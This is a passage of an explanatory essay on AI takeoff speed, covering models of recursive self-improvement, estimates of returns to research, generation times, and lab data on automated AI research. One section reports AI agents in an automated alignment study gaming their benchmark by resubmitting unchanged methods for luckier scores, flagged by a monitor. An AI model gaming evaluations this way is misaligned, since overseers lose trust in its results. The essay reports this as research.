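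The system itself may supply some of the effort, and Bostrom's crossover is the point at which it begins to supply most of it. Suppose people contribute a constant 10 units of effort and the system contributes an amount proportional to its capability. When the system contributes 1 unit, doubling its capability raises the total from 11 to 12. A doubling raises the total from 20 to 30 at the crossover, where the system contributes 10 units, and from 100 to 190 once it contributes 90. The feedback strengthens gradually, with no jump at the crossover. A human-led effort stays short of the crossover, so its pace depends on whether people can increase their own effort faster than the problems get harder.

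The ratio is close to a definition of recalcitrance, and it can't be used to predict anything until someone chooses a scale for capability. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, gives chess programs as an example. Their Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is the logarithm of a measure of strength based on the odds of winning, and on that measure the same progress is exponential. If the effort had been steady, recalcitrance would have been constant on the Elo scale and falling on the other.

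### The research model

To get predictions, one has to say how effort and recalcitrance depend on capability. Most recent work on AI takeoff borrows a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in the whole economy. Applied to AI software, it is

growth rate of *S* = *c* · *R*^λ · *S*^(−β).

- *S* is the capability of the software. Forethought counts software as having doubled when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.
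- *R* is research effort.
- λ, which lies between 0 and 1, reflects how much researchers get in one another's way or duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, a team four times as large makes progress only twice as fast.
- β, which is above 0, reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same team makes percentage gains half as fast once *S* has risen fourfold.
- *c* sets the overall pace. It is the growth rate when *R* and *S* are both 1.

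In Bostrom's terms, *R*^λ is the effective effort, and *S*^β/*c* is the recalcitrance of a proportional gain.

If people do the research, *R* does not depend on *S*. A fixed staff keeps slowing down, because *S*^(−β) shrinks as the software improves. If the staff grows at a constant rate *n*, progress settles at the pace where the extra effort exactly makes up for the extra difficulty. That happens when λ*n* equals β times the growth rate of *S*, so

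growth rate of *S* = (λ/β) · *n*.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, *r*. In steady growth, software doubles *r* times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is 2 and research effort doubles every four years, software doubles every two years.

If AI does the research on a fixed stock of hardware, the effort is proportional to *S*, since better software is equivalent to more researchers. Choosing units so that *R* = *S* gives

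growth rate of *S* = *c* · *S*^(λ−β).

Each doubling of *S* now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), which is above 1 only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* is above 1. When *r* is exactly 1, growth stays exponential. When *r* is below 1, the problems get harder faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress slows even though no person is involved.

Forethought illustrates this with a toy case. One AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four copies need four and a half months, and progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half. If that pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before,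 and infinitely many fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

### A thousandfold rise

The figures in this example are illustrative. Let *S* rise from 1 to 1,000, with *c* = 1 a year and β = 0.5. *R* starts at 1 in every case, so software initially grows at a rate of 1 a year and takes about eight months to double.

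With a fixed human staff, the time is

(1000^0.5 − 1) / 0.5 ≈ 61 years.

If the staff grows at a continuous rate of 0.4 a year and λ is 0.5, effective effort grows at 0.2 a year. The time *t* then satisfies

(1000^0.5 − 1) / 0.5 = (*e*^(0.2*t*) − 1) / 0.2, which gives *t* ≈ 13 years.

With AI researchers, λ = 0.4 makes *r* equal to 0.8, λ = 0.5 makes it 1 and λ = 0.6 makes it 1.2. The times are

(1000^0.1 − 1) / 0.1 ≈ 10 years for *r* = 0.8,

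ln(1000) ≈ 7 years for *r* = 1,

(1 − 1000^(−0.1)) / 0.1 ≈ 5 years for *r* = 1.2.

| Who does the research | Years for the thousandfold rise | Growth rate at the end, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed human staff | 61 | 0.03 |
| Human staff growing at 0.4 a year | 13 | 0.42 |
| AI, *r* = 0.8 | 10 | 0.5 |
| AI, *r* = 1 | 7 | 1 |
| AI, *r* = 1.2 | 5 | 2 |

Thirteen years falls within the estimate of three to twenty, but it does little to support that estimate because the staff would have to grow to about 175 times its original size. A laboratory of 100 people would need more than 17,000. A method-focused organisation is supposed to get its advantage from doing better work rather than hiring more people.

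In the model, improving researchers' work speeds progress more than adding researchers, because λ reduces only the gains from people working in parallel. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, calculate that having 30 times as many researchers would make software progress 2.8 times as fast, while having the same researchers think 30 times as fast would make it 5.5 times as fast. If the staff in the example stayed the same size and each member's productivity grew at 0.4 a year, the thousandfold rise would take about eight years. Productivity would have to rise by nearly 50% every year, until each person did the work of 25. The argument for the estimate already needed methods that make a whole organisation up to 50% more capable, and this scenario would need one such method every year.

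In the AI figures, the time needed changes fairly gradually as *r* passes 1. A thousandfold rise takes only twice as long at *r* = 0.8 as at *r* = 1.2, and both are faster than with the growing human staff. The gap is wider for larger rises. A millionfold rise takes about 30 years at 0.8, 14 at 1 and seven and a half at 1.2.

None of these times is a forecast, because nobody has measured β well or knows how large a rise in *S* separates today's AI from powerful intelligence. Halving β to 0.25 would cut the fixed staff's 61 years to about 18. The example also assumes that AI researchers start with the same combined effort as the people they replace, but a company could probably run a great many of them at once. Davidson and Houlden's median guess is that full automation would immediately make software progress eight times as fast. That would cut the example's AI times to about 15, 10 and 7.5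 months, so the initial jump would matter more than whether *r* is 0.8 or 1.2. All the AI figures also leave out any shortage of computing power for experiments.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research, because the same ratio applies to research by people. They need to know how fast software has improved and how fast research effort has grown.

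In a March 2025 paper, Forethought relies most on the research group Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. The computing power needed to train a vision system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch estimated research effort by counting the people publishing in the field. Its median estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4.

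Epoch's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. These are less relevant to today's leading AI. The figure for reinforcement learning, for example, measures how much data a system needs rather than how much computing power.

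Forethought also very roughly estimates an *r* of about 4 for algorithms in general, because their median efficiency on large problems improved by 28% a year while employment and degrees in computing grew by about 7% a year. Davidson had earlier estimated an *r* of about 7 for computer hardware, though some of the gains he attributed to research may have come from larger factories and more experienced workers.

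The software figures all measure efficiency, but AI software also improves in other ways. Forethought suggests that improvements made after the main training run could as much as double *r*, and that gains in capability could plausibly double it again. Its best guess is that *r* is perhaps between 1 and 4. That favours accelerating growth, but Epoch measured the cost of training a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on the cost of running one. The two costs have fallen at similar rates in image recognition, so using one in place of the other is reasonable but unproven.

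Five months later, Davidson and Houlden began from the same 1.4 and adjusted it for conditions after AI has automated AI research:

| Consideration | Running estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Epoch's figure for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Systems also improve after training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer make easy gains by adapting algorithms to ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
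| Easy improvements run out before 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden give a range from 0.4 to 3.6 around their final estimate of 1.2, which puts the chance of *r* being above 1 at about 60%. Their adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1. They first multiply by 2, a compromise between small machine-learning experiments that suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. With everything else unchanged, using 1.7 would make the final estimate almost exactly 1, and using 2.5 would make it about 1.5. How they weigh these two kinds of evidence can therefore decide whether progress accelerates in the central case.

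A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* worries that readers will mistake the formal presentation for evidence, and points out that half the inputs to one of the estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees. The complaint applies most strongly to the eightfold initial jump and to λ, for which Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence, and less to *r*, which at least starts from data. They call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

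Epoch's own researchers have become more doubtful about the data. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, first estimate *r* from the number of published papers and get central values above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with wide uncertainty in all three. They then try a different measure of research effort, the staff and computing power of the AI company OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They put the growth rate of computing at 1.3 a year, that of staff at 0.85 and that of software efficiency at 1.1. They give computing about two thirds of the weight, since that is roughly its share of research spending. The result is

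*r* = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This already falls just short of the threshold, and if computing power then stops growing, they divide *r* by about three to correct for that. Davidson and Houlden reduce *r* only from 4 to 3 for the same reason. This disagreement affects the answer more than any of the measurements does.

Both ways of measuring effort miss part of it. Language models use residual connections, a design feature inspired by work in computer vision, but a count of papers on language omits the people who did that work. A count of OpenAI's staff omits academics whose ideas the company used. Ho and Whitfill think academic effort has probably grown more slowly, in which case including it would raise *r*. They also object to stretching Jones's model so far. He designed it for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year. With enough researchers, it implies unlimited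 progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They recommend experiments such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they invent. This would directly test how far extra thinking can replace extra hardware. Historical data can't be used to separate the effects of the two because both have grown together.

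### Generation time

With *r* = 1.2, capability in the worked example becomes infinite after ten years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Modellers usually take the vertical asymptote, the date at which the curve goes to infinity, to mean that growth would be extremely fast until something outside the model stopped it. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) shows that the asymptote also depends on a hidden assumption in the equation that every improvement immediately starts helping with the next one.

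Each trip round a real feedback loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a speaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the howl builds up in steps of that length. In AI research, a better training method helps only after somebody has used it to train a system and put that system to work, which may take months.

If the generation time never falls below some minimum, there can be no vertical asymptote, because only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. In the worked example, with *r* still at 1.2 but improvements feeding back only once every six months, the thousandfold rise takes about seven years instead of five. After ten years, when the continuous version has become infinite, *S* is about 200,000. The pace still increases from one generation to the next.

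An asymptote requires capability to keep rising without limit and generation times to shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. The paper calls the second requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, satisfy it because they add up to two years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, do not, because their sum grows without limit even though each is shorter than the last. Yudkowsky's uploaded chip engineers satisfy the condition, since each doubling takes them half as long as the one before. Ray Solomonoff had published a similar model in 1985, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster.

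Whether there is an asymptote hardly depends on the size of each improvement. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* units of time and multiplies capability *A* by 2^*A*. In the second, the *n*th generation takes slightly less time, 1/*n*^1.01, and adds only 1/*n* to capability. Only the second loop has an asymptote, even though its improvements are much smaller.

That result is correct but a poor guide to how long a takeoff lasts. If *A* starts at 1, the loop without an asymptote reaches a 620-digit number after four generations, in just over two units of time. The loop with an asymptote takes more than 12,000 generations and over nine units of time to gain 10 points, and it becomes infinite only after about 100 units. For estimating when a system will be a thousand times as capable, the length of the next few generations and the gain in each are more useful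 to know than whether the loop has an asymptote. Ord acknowledges that his classification depends on what happens at infinity, and that real processes will depart from the equations before then.

### Between exponential and singular growth

The standard equation allows nothing between exponential growth and what Ord calls singular growth, in which the curve goes to infinity in a finite time. This gap is an artefact of the equation's form. Ord writes it as d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, and growth is singular if *r* is even slightly above 1. His *r* is the exponent 1 + λ − β, not the usual ratio λ/β. Both are above 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values usually differ. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 give 1.1 by his definition and 1.2 by the usual one.

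Other equations behave differently. In general, if capability grows at a speed *f*(*A*), the time it needs to go from *A*₀ to infinity is

∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to infinity.

The curve has an asymptote only if this integral is finite. For *f*(*A*) = *A* log(*A*), with natural logarithms, the integral is infinite, and capability follows *A*₀^(*e*^*t*), a double exponential. Starting from 10, capability reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three, but it remains finite at all times. Growth could follow this law if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. Ray Kurzweil, a well-known popular writer on the singularity, thought this form more plausible than one with an asymptote.

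If feedback is instantaneous, only a narrow family of equations produces growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time, and Ord says this class would be little more than a footnote. But if each generation takes some minimum time, all faster-than-exponential growth in his account is of this kind. Even a loop that adds *A*² in each generation, which would become infinite in finite time if feedback were instantaneous, produces only a double exponential.

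Rising growth rates are weak evidence of an approaching singularity. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as *e*^(0.05*t*²), which has no vertical asymptote. Measuring the returns to research over a limited period cannot establish whether there is an asymptote either, because that depends on how the system behaves at every later level of capability. An estimate of *r* above 1 is some evidence that growth will keep accelerating, but it covers only the range measured.

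### How short a generation can get

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. In AI research, designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, designing a better main training run takes months, and revising the software around a finished model takes seconds. The quickest of these research loops change only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements soon if the slower parts stayed the same.

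In the takeoff he sketches on this basis, people do the research at first, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, the generation time falls towards machine speed and growth is faster than exponential. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, if each generation still improves the system by a constant proportion. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling. Hardware, algorithms or data might set that ceiling, which could be far below the best intelligence that physics allows.

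Davidson and Houlden had already allowed for training time in one version of their model. They assume that each time progress becomes twice as fast, training must take half as long, and that AI researchers can achieve this by using some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of improving the system. On their rough figures, five doublings of software would double the pace of progress, and a sixth would be used to halve training time. Including training time in this way barely changes their results. The two papers are compatible over the range that matters for forecasts, since a generation time can fall a long way before it reaches a minimum. They would conflict if the minimum were high, at several weeks or months, and nobody has published a good estimate of it. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

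In a human-led effort, the generation time is the length of a round, which testing and teaching keep well above zero. Growth could still accelerate if each round brought a larger proportional gain than the last, but not because the rounds kept getting shorter, as in the runaway process that Solomonoff and Yudkowsky describe.

A takeoff can be fast even if the curve of progress has no asymptote. Ord notes that if automation made AI research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as people alone would make in a decade. Work that would take people three to twenty years would then take between four months and two years.

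## How much of the innovative work people still do

The estimate of three to twenty years assumes that people do the innovative work. Research can be split into four parts: choosing a question, proposing an idea, carrying out the idea and judging the result. The innovative work is choosing, proposing and judging. An effort remains human-led as long as people do these three, even if machines carry out every experiment.

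By late 2026, AI was carrying out much of the research at the leading laboratories. It could also propose good ideas when an automatic test could score them. People still chose most of the questions and judged most of the results that no test could score.

Automating only one part saves a limited amount of time. Suppose a group spends half its time carrying out ideas and half on the other three parts. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast and doesn't affect the second, a project takes

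0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55

of its former time. An effort of three to twenty years would then take between 20 months and 11 years, and even instant experiments would only bring it down to between 18 months and ten years. The even split is made up, but the principle is general, and engineers call it Amdahl's law: the parts that stay slow limit the total gain. Anthropic has run into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code became the bottleneck as Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more of it.

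### What the laboratories report

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

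Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, gives 1% for March, so nearly all of the rise happened in about five months. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it was at AL5, which would require Claude to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement.

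The 26% does not mean that Claude does a quarter of the inventing. Claude probably has many of the smaller ideas in the tasks it leads, but a person sets each task and supervises the work. The measurement also has weaknesses. Anthropic based it on internal records such as Slack messages, which may capture little of people's thinking about what to try next, and used its own models to do the rating. Claude's share of the progress may also differ from its share of the work, since one good decision can matter more than a thousand routine jobs. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic had over 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) doing research and engineering at any one time in August, but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

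Anthropic's figures for code are more dramatic and harder to interpret. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, reports that Claude's share of the code merged into its shared codebase was over 80% in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The number of lines each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But more lines don't necessarily mean better software, and writing code is mostly carrying out an idea that somebody already has.

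OpenAI uses a different milestone, an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has reached this goal. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, whereas before June their total running time had been below the human total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly cautions that this figure measures the work handed to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

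In OpenAI's data, its agents generally became more successful at tasks of several lengths between January and July. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These rates cover only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, so they probably leave out much of the most open-ended work.

The company also sorted its agents' output by type of research work. All types grew between January and August, especially technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the output. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. Some human support work is disappearing, however. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with faulty experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

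Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but the 81-page safety document for the release leaves this contribution out.

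### How long a task AI can carry out

The best-known independent measure is the time horizon, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at three and a half minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023), an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Since 2024 the horizon had doubled about every 89 days. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which makes little difference to the overall trend.

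The trend is now hard to measure for the most capable models. Anthropic quotes METR as finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so METR needs enough tasks that the model fails to estimate it. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, its results would look much the same whether its horizon was 20 hours or 100. METR therefore treats values above 16 hours as unreliable until it has longer tasks.

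A longer set of tasks would fix that problem, but it would still mainly measure how well models carry out ideas. METR's tasks come with a goal and a way to score the result, so the model doesn't have to decide whether the goal is worth pursuing. Real research tasks are often less clearly defined, so a 16-hour horizon is compatible with OpenAI's finding that people had to step in on much shorter tasks.

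### Ideas that a test can score

AI has advanced furthest in innovative work where a score can replace human judgement. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) examines whether AI agents could find ways to train undesirable behaviour out of language models. It covers ten kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to what the user believes) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful.

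For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. It could read the others' results and build on their code before its next proposal. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks, and a method was disqualified if it significantly damaged the small model's general abilities.

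The agents improved on the untrained model for all ten failures, including on a further benchmark they never saw. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of those the agents had practised on, and nearly always reduced the failure in simulated conversations of one, three and five turns.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one in all seven cases, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found no difference.

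That last result is the most direct evidence against the premise that people have to supply the ideas. The contest with the human researchers is weaker evidence, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers submitted their ideas once and could not revise them, whereas the agents scored roughly 150 methods and won with the best one, so they benefited more from luck. People also don't normally do research by thinking for eight hours without running an experiment.

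Most of the agents' ideas were also close to published ones. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which built on earlier work. When the experimenters accepted only proposals that another AI rated as sufficiently novel, the scores held up or improved. But in the simulated conversations, the novel method did much better against power-seeking and worse against sycophancy. The agents were very good at searching among known kinds of method, which is a large part of everyday research, but an organisation focused on methods also needs new kinds of method.

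People had done the rest of the innovative work before the agents started. They chose the ten failures and checked that the benchmarks measured them. After that, judging a method took no further human thought, so the agents could try hundreds of ideas. Even then, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score.

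One part of the study looks more like AI building its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a test of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That full training was presumably meant to do more than fix these ten failures, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet could have replaced it.

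### Questions with no score

Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, the model that had done so well on benchmarks, two research questions that had no benchmark. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model that works with tables could detect a change in the kind of data it receives. Because neither paper was public, the agents could not look up the findings. For each question, they had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and hardware for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the results as if for the conference.

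They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering had gone well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical problem they couldn't resolve was a bug in the software that ran them. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

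The graders thought the agents' initial hypotheses were sensible and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested these on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too quickly and retreated to less interesting claims. The agent working on the persona question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the other question, the other agent discarded all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind could exist. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000 budgets.

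The agents' problems were largely errors of judgement, some of which arose while they were carrying out their ideas. The choice of data determines whether an experiment can answer its question, even though it can seem like a detail. This makes it hard to separate out the work that people could safely hand over.

Each agent could also ask for reviews from other AI systems, including one that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance, even after as many as fifteen rounds. It raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but it listed the serious ones among many minor faults. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they failed to act on the serious faults and did not start again, although they had time.

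Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in AI review, because developers could use a reliable AI reviewer to train better AI researchers. But they could not show that the reviewer was reliable. Both papers it reviewed were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software to test whether the software around the model had caused the failures, and the model failed in similar ways. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these results from mid-2026 could soon be out of date.

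Other evidence suggests that AI's research judgement is improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of human and Claude decisions about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. This is a real gain on single decisions, but a project requires a long series of them. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment failed mainly by sticking with a bad decision after the evidence contradicted it.

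*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on making AI safe includes important tasks whose results are hard to check, and that automated research on them would contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. This could happen even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone, and a laboratory might then be confident in a wrong result. If this argument is right, people may need to keep judging results themselves even after AI becomes better than they are at proposing ideas, and they may not do it well.

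How much these limits slow AI development depends on how much of that work resembles the NeurIPS questions and how much resembles the search for better benchmark scores. Nobody outside the laboratories knows, as Kirgis and colleagues say. AI can already do a large part of the inventing if most progress comes from improving known scores, but people still do the most important work if progress depends on occasional new approaches, as Byrnes believes.

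### Whether research has sped up

None of these measures shows that AI itself is improving faster. OpenAI's researchers run more experiments than before, for example, but they also have much more computing power. Several companies also changed their training plans in 2026 for safety reasons, so the dates of new models don't reliably show how fast research is moving.

Surveys of staff give the largest estimates. Anthropic's researchers reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. People may be bad at judging their own gains. An earlier METR trial found that AI made software engineers less productive. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. Cunningham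 and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released with the model in September 2026, finds no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Individual researchers could still have become much more productive, because research also depends on computing power. One estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. If staff count for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

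Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff or computing power. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The condition is

*r* × *u* × 6.5 > 1.

Here *r* is the returns to research, and *u* is the proportional increase in research effort that one more point on the index brings. The 6.5 comes from past models and means that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about four and a half points. The paper sets *r* to 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent improving them have both roughly tripled each year. The acceleration then sustains itself if *u* is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model one point better would have to bring over 15% more research effort.

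Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. If the gain since then really is fourfold,

*u* = ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.09,

which is well short of the threshold. To reach it, the 16 points would have had to multiply research effort by nearly 12. If staff count for only a third of the effort, *u* falls to about 0.03.

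This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the value of *r* relies on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The paper also lists an estimate of a tenfold yearly gain. If effort still tripled, that would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 0.07, so 0.09 would be enough but 0.03 would not. Effort may also have grown faster, which would lower *r*. OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

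*u* may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If productivity rose by half over the first ten points and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last six, *u* was about 0.04 at first and 0.16 more recently, just above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think *u* has been increasing. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), where two of its authors work, describes the calibration as very loose and says they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

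Feedback too weak to sustain itself still speeds up research while people and computing power keep contributing. The left side of the condition then works like the feedback gain *k* in a research organisation whose members keep having ideas. When *r* is 1, it is about 0.56 if *u* is 0.09 and about 0.2 if *u* is 0.03. If those values lasted and nothing else changed, algorithmic efficiency would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop in the first case, and about 1.2 times as fast in the second. Ten years of work would then take a little over four years or about eight years, respectively.

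## What makes a takeoff slower

A feedback loop can shorten ten years of AI research to about four only if every other part of the research keeps up. Some steps take a fixed time no matter how capable the researchers are, and experiments need computing power that takes years to build. Even if a laboratory overcomes these limits, its AI may take much longer to change the economy, and companies or governments may decide to hold it back.

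### Steps that nobody can hurry

Amdahl's law has a simple general form. Suppose AI makes a fraction *f* of a project *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then goes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. As *s* grows without limit, this approaches 1/(1 − *f*). If nobody can shorten 20% of a research cycle, *f* is 0.8 and the cycle can never go more than five times as fast. Making the other 80% ten times as fast gives 3.6, and making it a hundred times as fast gives 4.8. At the limit, an effort of twenty years would still take four, and an effort of three years would take about seven months.

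*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example in which engineers spend 20% of their time producing candidate designs. A tool that does this 20 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.235 times as fast, and even an instantaneous tool would raise that only to 1.25. The paper offers these figures as an illustration and adds that real projects do not run strictly one step at a time. AI may also speed up checking and debugging, which would increase *f*, the share of the work that AI speeds up. The formula therefore gives a firm limit only for steps that AI will never speed up, and those are much harder to identify than the steps that are slow today.

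*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that nobody can shorten the human thinking that new problems require. AI agents take over the routine work, but adding more agents does not speed up the novel part. If that part is a tenth of the work, the whole project can go at most ten times faster. As a counterpoint, the paper mentions Gustafson's law, under which people can use extra capacity to do more in the same time instead of finishing the same job sooner. A group might test a hundred variants of a method in the week it used to spend on one. This helps if a good method is among the variants, but the group still has to think of the right kind of method. The limit disappears if AI can do the novel thinking, and agents have already matched people's ideas on problems where a test can score the ideas.

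Training is the main slow step in AI research. A single training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a laboratory spends six months preparing a new system and three months training it. If AI makes the preparation ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 9 months to 3.6. Even with instant preparation, it would still take three months.

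Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates how retraining would affect a takeoff that starts when AI has fully automated AI research. If training still takes three months at that point, the takeoff is unlikely to finish within ten months in the paper's simple models. Shorter training runs would allow a faster takeoff. But even ten or eleven months is fast in the ordinary sense, so today's training times alone would not make the takeoff slow.

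Developers can also reduce the delay by continuing to improve a finished model instead of training a new one from scratch or, as Davidson and Houlden assume, by using some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much either approach can help.

### Experiments and chokepoints

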